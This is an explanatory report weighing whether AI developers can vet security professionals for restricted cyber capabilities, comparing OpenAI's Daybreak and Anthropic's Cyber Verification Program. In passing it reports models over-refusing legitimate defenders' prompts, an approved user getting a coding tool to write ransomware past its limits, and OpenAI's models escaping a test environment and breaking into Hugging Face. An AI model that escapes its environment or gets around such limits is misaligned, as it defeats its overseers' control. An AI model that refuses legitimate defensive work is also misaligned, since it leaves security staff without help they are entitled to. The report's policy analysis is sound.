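# Can AI developers vet security users at large scale? The arguments and the evidence

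## What vetting means here, and how many people it would have to cover

AI developers restrict what their strongest models will do in computer security, because these models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, which is work that both security staff and criminals do. OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers, which are automatic filters that block requests and answers that look risky. Both companies lift some of the blocks for people and organizations they have vetted. OpenAI's program began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described its Blue and Red tiers in August 2026. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program (CVP) with three tiers. Vetting here means the whole process of deciding who may use the restricted capabilities, from the first check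 of a passport or company record to the review of what a user does after approval.

Vetting a few dozen large firms is a modest task, but vetting everyone with an honest reason to ask may not be. The difficulty depends on how many people there are and what the developer must find out about each one.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Suppose a scanner lists several hundred possible flaws in a company's software. Many will turn out to be harmless, and a security engineer wants to know which ones an intruder could use. The usual way to find out is to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a short program that proves a flaw is exploitable by triggering it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how developers could give defenders a head start with AI, uses the same example. The exploit helps the defender decide what to fix first, but an attacker can build the same code into malware.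 Security people call such work dual-use.

The engineer would send the model the code, point to the suspected flaw and ask for an exploit. A thief with a stolen copy of the code would send the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a simpler example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that can come before a patch or a break-in. OpenAI gave this ambiguity as its reason for a system based on identity and trust.

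A developer could also look harder at the request itself. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade requests by technical content and ignore the stated purpose. In one of their examples, a user first asks for a scan of a private codebase for common kinds of vulnerability, which contributes little to an attack. The user then asks for an exploit for any vulnerability found, which is a significant component of an attack. Finally, the user asks the model to look for targets on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and to run the exploit against them. Only this last request clearly reaches beyond the user's own systems, and a careful attacker would leave it out and do that part with other tools. A developer can use this grading to judge how dangerous a task is, but not to distinguish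 between two people who ask for the same task. Linder and colleagues accept that a user's intent "cannot be reliably deduced" from the request alone, and suggest tiers of access based on verification as one way to ease the problem.

A dishonest user can explain a request's purpose in the same words as an honest one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students had sent to AI models while defending live systems in a US collegiate competition. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, yet the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 21.8 percent of the prompts that mentioned the user's authorization, with phrases like "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6 percent of the others. The two groups of prompts may have differed in other ways, so a better test is to repeat the same tasks without the authorization phrases, which cut refusals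 from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. But if a model believed such phrases, any attacker could use them to get its help.

Anthropic draws the same conclusion for its own filters. In describing the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, it classified exploit development and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points) as "high-risk dual use". The company wrote that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and under what authorization. It expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

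### Three questions about an applicant

To call someone a known good actor, a developer has to answer three separate questions.

The first question is who the applicant is. An identity check establishes that the applicant is a particular real person or registered organization. The second is whether the applicant does legitimate security work of the kind the access exists for, which an eligibility check covers. The third is whether the system's owner has permitted this particular test. Security workers call that permission authorization, and without it the test is usually a crime. "Know your customer" (KYC), the banking practice of establishing who a customer is and what risk they pose before serving them, covers the first question and part of the second.

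Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A ransomware gang's programmer may hold a genuine passport. A penetration tester with ten years' experience and a good reference passes both the identity and eligibility checks, but can still use the model to attack a former employer's server. Conversely, the students in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied had permission for everything they were doing, yet many could show a reviewer no job, certificate or published research. Many companies also run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. The published terms can authorize a hunter whom neither the company nor the AI developer has ever identified.

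The answers also stay valid for different lengths of time. A person's identity hardly changes, and their line of work changes every few years. Authorization changes with every contract and every target, so a developer would have to check each job to verify it properly. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes one way around this. Applicants supply identity details and a separate description of their security work. Approval then covers work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, where consent is not in doubt. A firm that wants to use the model on its customers' systems must apply again for each service it offers. That second application describes the service rather than each customer's system, so the developer still relies on the firm to have its customers' permission.

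### How many people

The usual starting figure comes from ISC2, a professional body that certifies security workers. Its *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put the global security workforce at 5,468,173, but that number is less precise than it looks. ISC2 estimated the US workforce from surveys, official statistics and earlier trends, then used the result as a baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable count of their own. It left out China and India for lack of data. It also counted people responsible for securing their organizations regardless of how much of their time that took, and only 42 percent of respondents spent at least three quarters of the week on security. The next year's study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), dropped the estimate of how many more workers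 organizations need, because respondents now worried more about skills shortages than about headcount. Since the workforce had grown by only 0.1 percent in 2024, about 5.5 million is probably still a fair figure.

Most of these people have no need to write exploits. The largest specialties in the 2024 survey were governance and risk management, at 16 percent, and general management of security, at 14 percent. Security testing accounted for 2 percent. Vulnerability management, incident response (handling an ongoing break-in) and threat intelligence accounted for 3 percent each, and digital forensics for 1 percent. Multiplying those shares by the headcount gives the figures for the employed layers in the table below. The method is crude. The percentages are rounded, so 2 percent could mean from about 80,000 to 137,000 people, and 51 percent of respondents were managers or above, which suggests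 that the survey undercounts people who do hands-on testing.

Independent researchers mostly fall outside that count. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, has more than a million registered users, but *Asymmetry by Design* warns that most are probably inactive or hobbyists. The paper puts the number of skilled independent and academic researchers in the "tens of thousands", which is also a guess. The number of open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely available software, depends on whether it includes people who once published a small tool as well as those who maintain widely used libraries. ISC2's figure also leaves out students, because ISC2 surveyed people in workplaces.

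Some ordinary programmers who do no security work also trip the filters. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page from the time of the GPT-5.3-Codex model, warned programmers that automated detection might wrongly flag their activity as suspicious and reroute them to a less capable model. They could regain access to the better model by joining the trusted-access program. The size of this group depends on how the AI developer sets its filters. Anthropic, for instance, deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a "safety margin", and made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

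| Layer | Rough size | Plausible need for special access |
|---|---|---|
| Employed security testers | 110,000 | Yes, since breaking in is the job |
| Skilled independent and academic researchers | Tens of thousands | Yes |
| Specialists in vulnerability management, incident response, threat intelligence and forensics | 550,000 | For part of their work |
| Security generalists | 660,000 | Now and then |
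| The rest of the security workforce | 4.1 million | Rarely |
| Open-source maintainers | No reliable count | When they must confirm a reported flaw |
| Students | No reliable count | For courses and contests that involve attacks |
| Ordinary programmers | Depends on the filters | No, if the filters work well |

The third row is the hardest to judge because the need for vetting depends on what the filters block. Anthropic listed incident response and reverse engineering malware among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. But on its October 2026 page about the CVP, it warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Maintainers are less likely to be blocked, at least on paper, because the same page says anyone may use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The blocks may still apply when a maintainer wants to prove that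 a vulnerability is exploitable.

So a program that served only people who attack systems for a living would have to cover 100,000 to 200,000 people. If all the specialists in the third row applied too, the total would be roughly 700,000, and the generalists would push it past a million. These numbers may be low because they are based on present job descriptions. A generalist at a small company who now pays an outside firm for a yearly test could do much of that work with a capable model, and would then need access too.

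The rule for who qualifies matters even more than the number of people to vet. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security-research policy, a proposed British legal defense for security research would protect only UK nationals who hold active chartered status from the UK Cyber Security Council. Such a rule is easy to check but excludes nearly everyone it should help, since only about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals, or fewer than one in 200, would qualify.

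A developer might have to review far fewer applications than there are users. Anthropic takes one application per organization and lets the organization's administrators assign the seats, and only 2 percent of ISC2's respondents worked alone. With this approach, the developer has to trust each employer's choice of users.

### What would count as feasible

From here on, "feasible at scale" means that vetting passes four tests at once for a population of this size.

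A vetting program must produce few harmful approvals. Approving someone who should be refused is a false acceptance, and some false acceptances do much more harm than others. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, so approving a hundred amateur attackers could do less harm than approving one capable criminal group. The harm also depends on how much the access adds to what an attacker can already do. An attacker who can do the same with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, gains little from a wrongful approval.

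Vetting must also produce few false rejections, in which legitimate users are refused. The harm from these is harder to see because it consists of security flaws that nobody found in time. It can also fall more heavily on freelancers, students and researchers without a well-known employer.

Vetting must be fast enough for the work the user needs to do. Anthropic aims to send a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days. A firm planning next month's penetration test can wait that long, but a hospital with an intruder in its network would need to have applied beforehand.

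Finally, both sides must be able to bear the burden of vetting. The developer pays for reviewers, software and appeals. Applicants must complete paperwork and often give up some privacy. The CVP requires Anthropic to retain users' data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations, and a tester's data may include a client's secrets. The burden will be heavier for a small consultancy than for a bank.

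Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. A developer can avoid all harmful approvals by refusing everyone, or eliminate delay by approving everyone, so success on only one test is little evidence that its vetting works.

There are two positions on whether any developer can pass all four. One is that the task is inherently unmanageable, because honest users are numerous and share no license or employer, while an attacker can imitate almost any sign of good purpose. On this view, more staff and better software would reduce one kind of error only by increasing another.

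The other position is that the failures so far are due to poor execution, because the filters are imprecise and the procedures are new. On this view, more precise filters would greatly reduce the number of people who need to apply, and developers could vet the rest with help from employers and other institutions that already know them.

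## How OpenAI and Anthropic vet security users today

OpenAI began by offering an identity check to individuals who wanted fewer refusals, while Anthropic began by choosing a small group of organizations itself. By December 2026, their arrangements were much the same. An individual can join the lowest tier after an identity check, but only organizations can apply for the tiers meant for offensive work.

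### How the programs grew

In February 2026 OpenAI set up an automated identity check for individuals, and its models would refuse less of the security work of those who passed. It also gave a limited set of organizations more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described a plan to expand access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also reported these numbers as a plan, so they don't show how many people OpenAI has approved since. Even if OpenAI has met its aim, thousands of individuals would be a small fraction of the 100,000 to 200,000 people who attack systems for a living.

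OpenAI wanted to reach that size mainly through automation. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed using objective criteria, such as identity verification, instead of manual decisions. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who uses them.

OpenAI moved more cautiously at the upper levels of access. It trained separate models that refuse less and gave each one to a limited group first. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also analyze compiled programs without their source code, to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. In August OpenAI introduced the two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and put a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Red. A month later it promised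 essential services $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, so it is now recruiting applicants as well as screening them.

The newest model of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5, and only a limited number of Red customers can use it at first. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model had found at least 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them.

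According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope its user sets. Part of the training imitated an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large online code repository. The training should help an honest tester whose AI agent might otherwise stray onto a system outside the contract, but it does not show whether the system's owner agreed to the scope.

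Anthropic started in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) listed Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. These companies are so well known that Anthropic would not need to check whether they exist or do security work.

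Anthropic offered other users the first version of the CVP. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it as a free program for professionals whose legitimate dual-use work triggered the filters. It had one level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos remained available only through Glasswing. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out plans to expand the CVP, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

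The expansion came in October, when Anthropic divided the CVP into Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models, so a freelance researcher with Defense Access can use a later Mythos model than the one Anthropic reserved for its chosen partners in April. Defense Access does not allow the researcher to use it for penetration testing or exploit development.

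### How an individual applies

To join Daybreak Blue, a freelance bug bounty hunter must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in one of the regions where OpenAI offers the program.

OpenAI divides the application into six steps:

1. The freelancer signs in on the ChatGPT website and opens a setup checklist.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They register at least two other ways to sign in, one of which must be a hardware security key. This is a small physical device holding a cryptographic secret that nobody can copy to another device.
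3. They save a set of recovery keys and sign in again.
4. They verify their identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this includes a government ID check.
5. They choose which hardware key to use for Daybreak.
6. They check whether OpenAI has given them access.

OpenAI announced the hardware-key rule in August for all individual members, with a deadline of September 1, and later gave existing members until October 1. The rule makes it harder for an attacker who would fail the checks to steal the account of someone who passed them, a risk that better vetting cannot remove. It also burdens honest members. Those who turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key lose their approval and must verify their identity again. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

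None of the six steps requires the freelancer to prove that they do security work, and the published checklist is almost entirely about identity and account security. During its review, OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security experience and plans, and it considers whether the person can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Completing the checklist does not guarantee approval, and support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

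The same freelancer could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access from a paid Claude account. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and may ask for a live selfie. The freelancer also describes their security work and accepts the program's terms. Evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a public bug bounty profile, helps. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

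Anthropic's account-security rules are less strict than OpenAI's, but the difference is shrinking. Defense Access now requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and applicants must replace their API keys (the codes that let other software use the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second proof must resist phishing, and long-lived API keys will stop working.

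Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it approves the freelancer, access turns on automatically on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans and covers only that person. The access allows independent bounty hunting within each program's rules, but not client work. A refused applicant can try again after seven days. Higher tiers are closed to individuals, whatever their experience. OpenAI also closes Daybreak Red to individuals, although it acknowledges that some may have access as an exception.

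### How a testing firm applies

A firm of a dozen penetration testers would want the higher tier at each company, because its clients pay it to break into their systems.

Any employee of a firm can start an application to OpenAI, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. OpenAI may ask about the firm's security capabilities, the work it plans to do and other "verification or trust information". Its help pages do not list which documents would satisfy a reviewer, so it is hard for a small firm to judge its chances. A large contract does not guarantee access.

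After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular employees or API projects. An employee using Codex must then turn on a Daybreak switch before making a request. All firms approved for Red may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and tighter security. For instance, a firm using it through the API must connect from approved internet addresses.

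OpenAI lets the firm test a client's system if the client has explicitly authorized the test. The firm may not give the client access to Daybreak or put Daybreak inside a product that clients use. OpenAI has a separate partner program for services of that kind.

Anthropic publishes far more about the evidence it wants. A firm needs an Enterprise or API account to apply for Red Team Access, and an owner or administrator must submit the application. They give the firm's legal name, address and registration number. They also attest, on the firm's own word, that it has a set of security measures in place, including phishing-resistant sign-in, devices that the firm controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks.

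The firm must also show that it does offensive security work. One of the following is enough, if it is in the firm's own name:

- a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities
- the right to assign CVE numbers
- full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association
- a testing accreditation, such as those from the industry body CREST

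A smaller firm without any of these must meet four requirements, though a single recent CVE credit would exempt it from all of them. It must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also provide a client reference, redacted contract or redacted test report from the past 12 months.

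Anthropic sets different requirements for in-house red teams, meaning employees who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses. The team must show that its employer has a real security program, for example with a recognized security certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, give its rough size and offer some evidence of skill. Both in-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic accepts a general assurance of this and does not review each test.

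Anthropic gives a general figure of seven business days for reviews, but its targets now vary by tier. The target for Red Team applications is two weeks, and Anthropic says high demand is slowing reviews. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access can use that tier while it waits for a Red Team decision.

Red Team Access covers up to 75 users, all of whom must belong to the team named in the application. On the API, every administrator also counts toward the limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back under.

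At this point, a testing firm still needs the separate approval for client work, which is most of its business. The usual route is what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. To apply, the firm describes how the service runs, gives a security contact and names a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. It accepts this application only after it has approved the firm for a tier, so even if Anthropic meets its own targets, the firm would wait about three weeks in total before using Red Team Access on a paying job.

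Specialized Access is for a few teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. To qualify, a team must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but does not say whether officials only advise or can block an approval. The tier allows up to 25 users and has no target review time.

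| Tier | Who may apply | What applicants must provide | Users per organization | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; a separate review for organizations | Chosen by administrators | None given |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification; no published list of documents | Chosen by administrators | None given |
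| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Proof of offensive security work and attested security measures | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | 25 | None |

### What happens to users' data

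Anthropic makes few exceptions to the CVP's data-retention rule. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. It offers the CVP on Amazon's Bedrock service only to organizations with an exemption, because people cannot yet review alerts from automatic monitoring there.

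OpenAI can grant customers the right to have their data deleted immediately, but Daybreak approval does not include that right. Customers who have it must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

Individual members have less control over their data. Johnson reported that OpenAI told members in the fall that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared they would be training a competitor to their own business. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that members could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

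### What each tier unlocks

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared the company's levels of access using related requests at each level about a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The default version of GPT-5.5 declined to write a proof-of-concept exploit. With trusted access, the level that became Blue, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It offered only defensive help when asked to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it.

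These are single examples that OpenAI chose. The company gave numbers in August, in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It had built an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as those for bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine or combining several exploits into one attack. The results were as follows:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
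|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection. Applicants who pass the checks for Blue no longer face the automatic filters around the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse the most aggressive requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse far fewer of these.

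The test measures only whether the model responds, so a response counted as complete may contain code that does not work. OpenAI, which wrote the test, did not say how many requests it included, so the half-point gap between default access and Blue could be chance. The requests are also extreme. One published example asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies, as a thief's malware would. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the malware analysis, incident response and patch testing for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

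They also understate what a bad actor could gain from Blue. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported results on ExploitBench, where an AI agent has to turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting, which limits the agent to 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Sol also did better at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on a different test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits.

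So Blue users can get the model to do serious exploit development, at least when the task looks like research in a closed environment. They mostly cannot get help with requests that look like an attack on a real target, but a careful attacker can do that part with other tools. This makes wrongly approving someone for Blue a bigger mistake than it would appear from the 2.0 percent figure.

On OpenAI's newest models, however, Blue gives users much less extra access. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red lifts them. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, except for Blue users whose organization also has Red approval. An individual who passed every check in the fall therefore gets no extra access on OpenAI's strongest general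 model. OpenAI has said it is working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies only the filters. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing, exploit development and building offensive tools. Specialized Access extends this to critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

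The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access is hard to draw in practice. Anthropic puts validation and exploit development in different tiers, but validating a vulnerability usually means writing an exploit.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and extortion, among other things. Approval for security work also doesn't change its biology safeguards, even for teams with Specialized Access.

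Both companies thus check users lightly for limited access and closely for much wider access. This reduces the number of people they must examine closely, partly by leaving people out. Skilled independent researchers, who may number in the tens of thousands, cannot apply for the offensive tiers in their own name. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organization, which may help some academics, but freelancers have no similar route.

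Close checking would have to grow a great deal to cover even employed testers. Anthropic would need to approve nearly 1,500 organizations, at 75 users each, to reach all 110,000 of them. The real number would be much higher, because a firm with only a dozen testers needs its own review too.

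## The case that vetting at this scale cannot be managed

Reviewing several thousand organizations would be slow and expensive, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hire people to do it. The strongest objections to vetting concern problems that more reviewers would not solve. These objections come from security researchers, policy analysts, an open letter and a panel discussion. Few of these sources deal with vetting in particular, so the overall case and several of its steps are reconstructions.

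Someone who claims that vetting can't work could mean any of three things:

- It is impossible. No procedure, at any price, would keep both harmful approvals and wrongful refusals low across hundreds of thousands of people.
- It is possible only for large organizations. A developer can check a bank's red team, but not a self-taught freelancer.
- It is possible but not worth the cost. A developer could sort applicants well enough, but attackers have other tools, so the benefit would not justify the delays, the loss of privacy and the refused defenders.

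Critics often confuse the question of whether developers can vet users at this scale with the question of how useful vetting would be. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that AI companies' guardrails are "not going to work in the long term" because people will pass around open models that have no guardrails. This is a reason to think vetting is less useful, not that it can't be done, since even a developer that vetted its own users perfectly could not stop people from sharing open models.

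### Security work has no register

A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can look up the doctor's license. An AI company has nothing similar for security workers, which suggests this argument:

1. A developer can check a very large population accurately only if it has a reliable list of the people who belong to it.
2. Security work requires no license, and no institution keeps a complete list of those who do it.
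3. Without a list, reviewers must judge each applicant from scattered evidence such as job titles, conference talks and references.
4. A developer therefore cannot vet hundreds of thousands of security workers accurately.

Schneier comes closest to making this argument in print, though in an essay about AI misuse generally. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, but very few of them use that knowledge to do harm. Schneier credits their long training, which teaches an ethical code along with the skills. AI lets people break into computers without such training. Long training may also put off people who want quick results. Either way, a developer would learn more about a user from a professional register than from the user's name, because everyone on the register would have spent years under supervision.

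The argument's weak point is its first premise. Several partial lists can substitute for a complete one in many cases, and Anthropic already relies on some, such as the CVE catalog. The argument still holds for people who appear on no list, such as students, newcomers and self-taught freelancers. It therefore supports the claim that vetting is possible only for organizations and for people with a public record.

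Some of the lists may also become less informative. Internet security engineer Eric Rescorla noted in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI to find flaws. If an ordinary model can find a flaw, a credit for finding it is weaker evidence about the person who reported it.

### A verified name does not reveal intent

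A developer can check an applicant's name, employer and published work before approval, but not what the applicant will do afterward. Honest people sometimes later run into debt, fall out with an employer or let someone else use their account. So even accurate vetting cannot ensure that approved users behave well.

An approved user can also get more than the approval is meant to cover. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Anthropic approved the security practitioner Graham Helton for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days after Helton registered for its program. The approval excluded activities such as writing ransomware, but Helton got Anthropic's coding tool to write it anyway, and concluded that the remaining limit was more of a suggestion than a hard control. Helton was testing the limit and meant no harm, and the approval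 was for one broad category rather than one of the current tiers. Still, the test shows that the restrictions that remain after approval can be weak.

Access can spread inside an approved organization, too. Nik Kale warned in TechRadar that a capability can be officially restricted but widely available in practice if support staff, contractors and business partners can all get into the same system. The developer has checked the organization and perhaps the administrator, but not these people.

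Every employer faces the same uncertainty about intent. Banks let clerks handle money without knowing what they intend, partly because a clerk who steals will probably lose the job and go to court. Identity checks help AI developers deter misuse in a similar way, since they can close an account and give the police a real name. There can also be safeguards after approval. Johnson reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about its users' intent.

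These replies work less well for attackers whom no court is likely to reach, such as criminals in a country that tolerates attacks on foreigners. But the argument is mostly about the limits of any check before approval, whatever the number of applicants. The staff of a program with fifty members can't know what those members will do next year, but they may know all fifty well enough to notice when something changes, which is much harder with 100,000.

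### Stronger models leave less room for error

Suppose a developer approves *N* people, a share *p* of them misuse the access, and each misuser does on average *D* more damage than they could have done without it. The expected extra damage is *N* × *p* × *D*. To keep it below some limit *L*, the developer must keep *p* below *L* / (*N* × *D*).

If a new model makes each misuser ten times as destructive, the share of harmful approvals must fall to a tenth of what it was. But checks of passports and references do not become ten times as accurate, and the number of honest applicants stays the same or grows. On this argument, models will eventually become so capable that no available check is accurate enough for developers to approve everyone with an honest reason to use them.

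This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but OpenAI accepts part of it. In April 2026 the company wrote that models trained to be more permissive for security work "require more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls". It also expected future models to need broader defenses than current ones.

If one or two people among many thousands would cause most of the damage, a developer could go years without a serious incident and still not know whether its checks were good or it had been lucky.

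A critic can question whether *L* should stay fixed. A stronger model also helps honest users find and fix more flaws, so refusing them leaves more flaws unfixed, and it may be reasonable to accept more risk in return for more protection. This objection works for ordinary crime but is less persuasive for an attack that shuts down a power grid, because patches elsewhere would not make up for the damage.

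*D* can also fall over time. It measures only the damage that the access adds, which shrinks as defenders patch their systems and as rival models catch up. A developer can therefore start with a few users and add more later. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, two months after it launched with a small group. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged that program with the CVP by October.

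This staged approach handles dangerous new models by keeping *N* small at first, which partly supports the argument against large-scale vetting. The argument gives a good reason to expect that most legitimate users will have to wait for the newest models, however good the checks are, but it does not show that large-scale vetting is impossible.

### Attackers persist, and everyone has open models

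The fourth argument concerns who gives up and what they use instead:

1. Passing the checks takes time, money and paperwork.
2. A determined attacker expects a large payoff and will buy, forge or build whatever the checks require. An honest freelancer who needs the model a few times a year will give up sooner.
3. Anyone who fails or gives up can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good.
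4. Vetting therefore turns away honest people and does little to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers.

The second step is a reconstruction, and its strength depends on how well identity checks resist fraud. The third step has many defenders. Rescorla wrote that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. In Rescorla's view, restrictions can at most force well-funded attackers onto open-weight models, where they must supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, with little loss of ability, and nobody can recall the model once it is public.

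The Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued a warning about AI and cyberattacks in June 2026. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) read this as a sign that the agencies no longer think AI's offensive capabilities can be limited to benign users. When OpenAI launched its own vetting program in February, it had predicted that there would soon be many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones.

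#### How far behind the open models are

These critics disagree about the size of the gap. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said on a panel that China was three to six months behind the United States (Broadband Breakfast, *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed*, 2026). Rescorla said the best Chinese models have historically lagged by six months to a year, but noted that two recent open-weight ones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, did about as well on some tasks. Schneier went furthest, calling smaller open models "just as good", especially when several work together.

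Part of the disagreement comes from people comparing different abilities. In June, more than 100 security leaders signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which called for the US government to lift an order restricting two of Anthropic's models. They wrote that Mythos-class models were quite good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Media reported that the signatories believed several other models, including the open Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do the code review that had prompted the order. But the letter's organizer, Alex Stamos, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn the resulting proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise described the gap between open and closed models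 as much narrower than before but put closed models ahead on the hardest exploitation work.

In mid-2026, open models were close behind at finding flaws but further behind at turning them into complete attacks. Building complete attacks is closer to what the offensive tiers unlock, so the argument is stronger against restrictions on ordinary code review than against the checks for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access.

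The argument is also in tension with itself. If open models are nearly as good, an attacker has little reason to spend months faking a career. If attackers do so anyway, the restricted model must be worth far more to them than the open ones, so there is some benefit in keeping it from them. Critics could answer that state-backed groups will work to pass the checks while ordinary criminals use open models, but the checks would then still keep the strongest models from ordinary criminals.

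#### When defenders switch

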